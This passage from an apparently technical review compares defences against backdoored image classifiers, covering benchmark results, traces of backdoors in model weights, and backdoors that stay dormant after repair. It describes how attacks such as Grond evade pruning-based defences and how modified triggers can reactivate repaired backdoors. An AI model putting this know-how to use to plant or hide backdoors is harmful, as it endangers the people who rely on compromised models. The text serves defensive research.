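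Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they say probably understates how well several of them work. Tuning might therefore restore NAD's performance on ImageNet. A real defender can tune a method to preserve clean accuracy, but would need the trigger to tune it for a lower ASR.

Results could also vary between runs. When Abad and colleagues ran one BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. A small lead in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

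### Higher poisoning rates and easier repairs

BackdoorBench covered eight attacks in 2022, and the version that Wu, Chen and colleagues published in a journal in August 2025 covers 20 attacks and 32 defences. It has results for 11,492 pairings of attack and defence, at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%.

Without a defence, the ASR usually rose with the poisoning rate. It also rose with the poisoning rate when activation clustering or spectral signatures was used, probably because these defences missed more poisoned images. But with fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse, the ASR on CIFAR-10 typically rose at first and then fell sharply at the highest poisoning rates.

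Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the label-consistent attack, which, like SIG, leaves the labels correct. Before the repair, the model trained with a 5% poisoning rate correctly classified 99% of the clean images set aside for fine-tuning, while the model trained with a 10% rate correctly classified only 92%. Because of these extra errors, fine-tuning changed the second model's weights more and damaged its backdoor.

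They conclude that more poisoning makes a backdoor easier to find and remove, but that may be too general. On CIFAR-10, poisoning at a rate of 10% with correct labels alters every training image in the target class. As with SIG, the model may then fail on ordinary images of that class, which would explain most of the fall from 99% to 92%. WaNet uses false labels, so unaltered images remain in the target class.

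SIG shows a similar change between 5% and 10% poisoning. ANP removed 328 neurons from the SIG model at 5% and 466 at 10%. After the repair, the triggered images still formed a cluster in the model's features at 5% but not at 10%.

SIG's results at high poisoning rates also come from a narrow range of datasets. SIG keeps the labels correct, so it can poison only images from the target class. Each class holds 1% of the training images in CIFAR-100 and 0.5% in Tiny ImageNet, so SIG cannot be included in comparisons at a 5% poisoning rate on either dataset.

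For WaNet, the details of the repair matter at least as much. In the 2022 supplement, Wu and colleagues write that fine-tuning removes WaNet backdoors effectively, but in the DECK comparison the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 80.71% after fine-tuning. Both groups used 5% of the training data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 passes through that data. Differences in training length or learning rate could explain the disagreement, so papers that list "fine-tuning" as a baseline may be testing quite different repairs.

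The supplement also reports tests on a vision transformer. Fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR but also lowered clean accuracy, and a third defence had almost no effect on most attacks.

### Traces in the model's weights

An attacker can hide a backdoor from people who look at the images and still leave clear traces in the trained model's parameters (its weights). Xu and Koffas call the absence of such traces stealth in parameter space. They tested 12 attacks against 17 defences.

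One way to look for traces is trigger-activated change, or TAC, which measures how strongly each neuron k reacts to the trigger:

TAC(k) = average of |aₖ(B(x)) − aₖ(x)|

Here aₖ is the neuron's activation, x is a clean image and B(x) is the same image with the trigger. A backdoor is prominent if a few neurons have much higher values than the rest. Calculating these values requires the trigger, so this is a tool for researchers rather than defenders.

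A defender can get related information from the weights alone. If a neuron computes w · h from its inputs h, changing the inputs by d changes the output by at most ‖w‖ · ‖d‖, where double bars mean the length of a vector. Neurons with unusually large weights can therefore react unusually strongly to a small change. Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) uses a measure of this kind to choose which neurons to remove, so it needs no images.

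Xu and Koffas found that attacks designed to be invisible in images, or to blend in with clean images in the model's features, still produced prominent backdoor neurons. They suggest that the invisible attacks rely on especially influential features because a small change to the pixels must have a large effect inside the network to change the prediction. They give WaNet as one example of an attack that evades Neural Cleanse but leaves clearly separate features.

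Nine of the 17 defences change the model. Four remove neurons (fine-pruning, ANP, CLP and RNP), and the other five retrain the model, using methods that include ordinary fine-tuning and I-BAU. Xu and Koffas report that defences of these kinds easily weakened the existing attacks, which agrees with the DECK comparison, where most methods removed WaNet. But only pruning directly exploits prominent neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning can succeed without locating the backdoor, so its success is weaker evidence that the traces matter.

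BackdoorBench also measured the sharpness of the loss, or how quickly the model's error rises as its weights change. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the loss on triggered images was flat for SIG and could be very sharp for WaNet. Small weight changes might therefore disrupt WaNet's backdoor more than SIG's, which could help explain why repair methods removed it more easily, but the paper did not test this link.

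The advantage for defenders may not last. Xu and Koffas designed an attack, Grond, that spreads the backdoor over more neurons by limiting the most prominent backdoor weights during training. It withstood the defences better than the 12 existing attacks it was compared with, and adding the same training step to those attacks made most of them harder to remove. DFST's detoxification may have a similar effect.

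### Dormant backdoors after repair

A low ASR after a repair shows that the attacker's original trigger no longer works. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) examined whether the backdoor itself was also gone. They applied six repair methods to backdoored models, including a WaNet model for CIFAR-10 with an ASR of 98.90%. Five methods reduced this ASR to below 1%. Neural Cleanse left it unchanged, possibly because it did not flag the model as backdoored and so never began the repair.

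To look for what remained, Zhu and colleagues identified the neurons most closely tied to the trigger in each backdoored model. They then compared how these neurons responded to triggered images before and after repair. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over the network's layers of

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

where S is the similarity to the original backdoored model. A value of 1 means that the neurons respond as they did before the repair, and 0 means that they respond like those of a clean model. If the similarity is 0.8 for the repaired model and 0.4 for the clean one, the coefficient is 0.67.

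The coefficient often stayed high even when the ASR was close to zero. FST, a repair that resets the model's final layer, left the WaNet model with an ASR of 0.26%, the lowest of the six. Yet across the attacks, FST left notably strong traces of the backdoor. Resetting the last layer apparently breaks the connection between the backdoor and the label without removing the backdoor from earlier layers.

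The coefficient probably overstates how much of the backdoor remains. A repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, while the clean model is trained separately, so the repaired model would somewhat resemble the backdoored one even if the backdoor were completely gone. Comparing neurons unrelated to the trigger would help show how much of the similarity comes from starting with those weights.

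Zhu and colleagues also found that modified triggers could reactivate the backdoor in many of the repaired models. Similar changes can fool models that never had a backdoor, so they tested clean models as a control. Averaged over four combinations of network and dataset, the strongest version of the test succeeded on 79.3% of images for repaired models and 61.7% for clean ones. With the same network, the gap was 31 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet but only 9 on CIFAR-10, where much of the success came from weaknesses that clean models share.

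The ASR therefore measures whether the known trigger still works, but it does not reliably show whether a model is as safe as one that never had a backdoor. BackdoorBench also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly. This catches a repair that only replaces the target label with another wrong answer, but it uses the original trigger too, so it cannot reveal a dormant backdoor either. A stronger test would compare how the repaired model and a clean one respond to changed triggers and how they work internally.

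These experiments provide the most evidence about WaNet. Zhu and colleagues tested SIG only on CLIP, and did not test photo filters or DFST. DECK was not among the six repair methods they tested, so a dormant backdoor could remain despite DECK's low ASR against DFST.

### How often researchers test each attack

BackdoorBench includes SIG and WaNet among its 20 attacks, but not the filter attack or DFST. Abad and colleagues tested only WaNet of the four. The table extends this count to 15 studies of defences.

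| Purpose | Studies | SIG | Filter | DFST | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning models | BEAGLE, FeatureRE, UNICORN, DISTIL, DFBScanner, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Checking images | CCA-UD, RPP, SCR, UltraClean, the CLIP study of backdoor samples | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Repairing models | DECK, Zhu and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Comparing defences | BackdoorBench, Abad and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
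| Total | 15 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 14 |

The count covers only a sample of papers and leaves out those that introduced their own trigger. It confirms that researchers test SIG and WaNet much more often than the filter attack and DFST. Some of the SIG entries are loose matches, since they include tests with false labels or on CLIP.

The filter attack's total understates the evidence on it, because the TrojAI competition produced hundreds of models with filter backdoors. Most of that evidence covers the same five filters on artificial traffic signs.

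The two studies that tested defences against DFST, BEAGLE and DECK, both had authors who had helped to create the attack. Independent tests may be scarce partly because DFST takes a lot of work to run. Wu and colleagues say they left out methods with many steps or settings because the results are hard to reproduce, though they do not name DFST.
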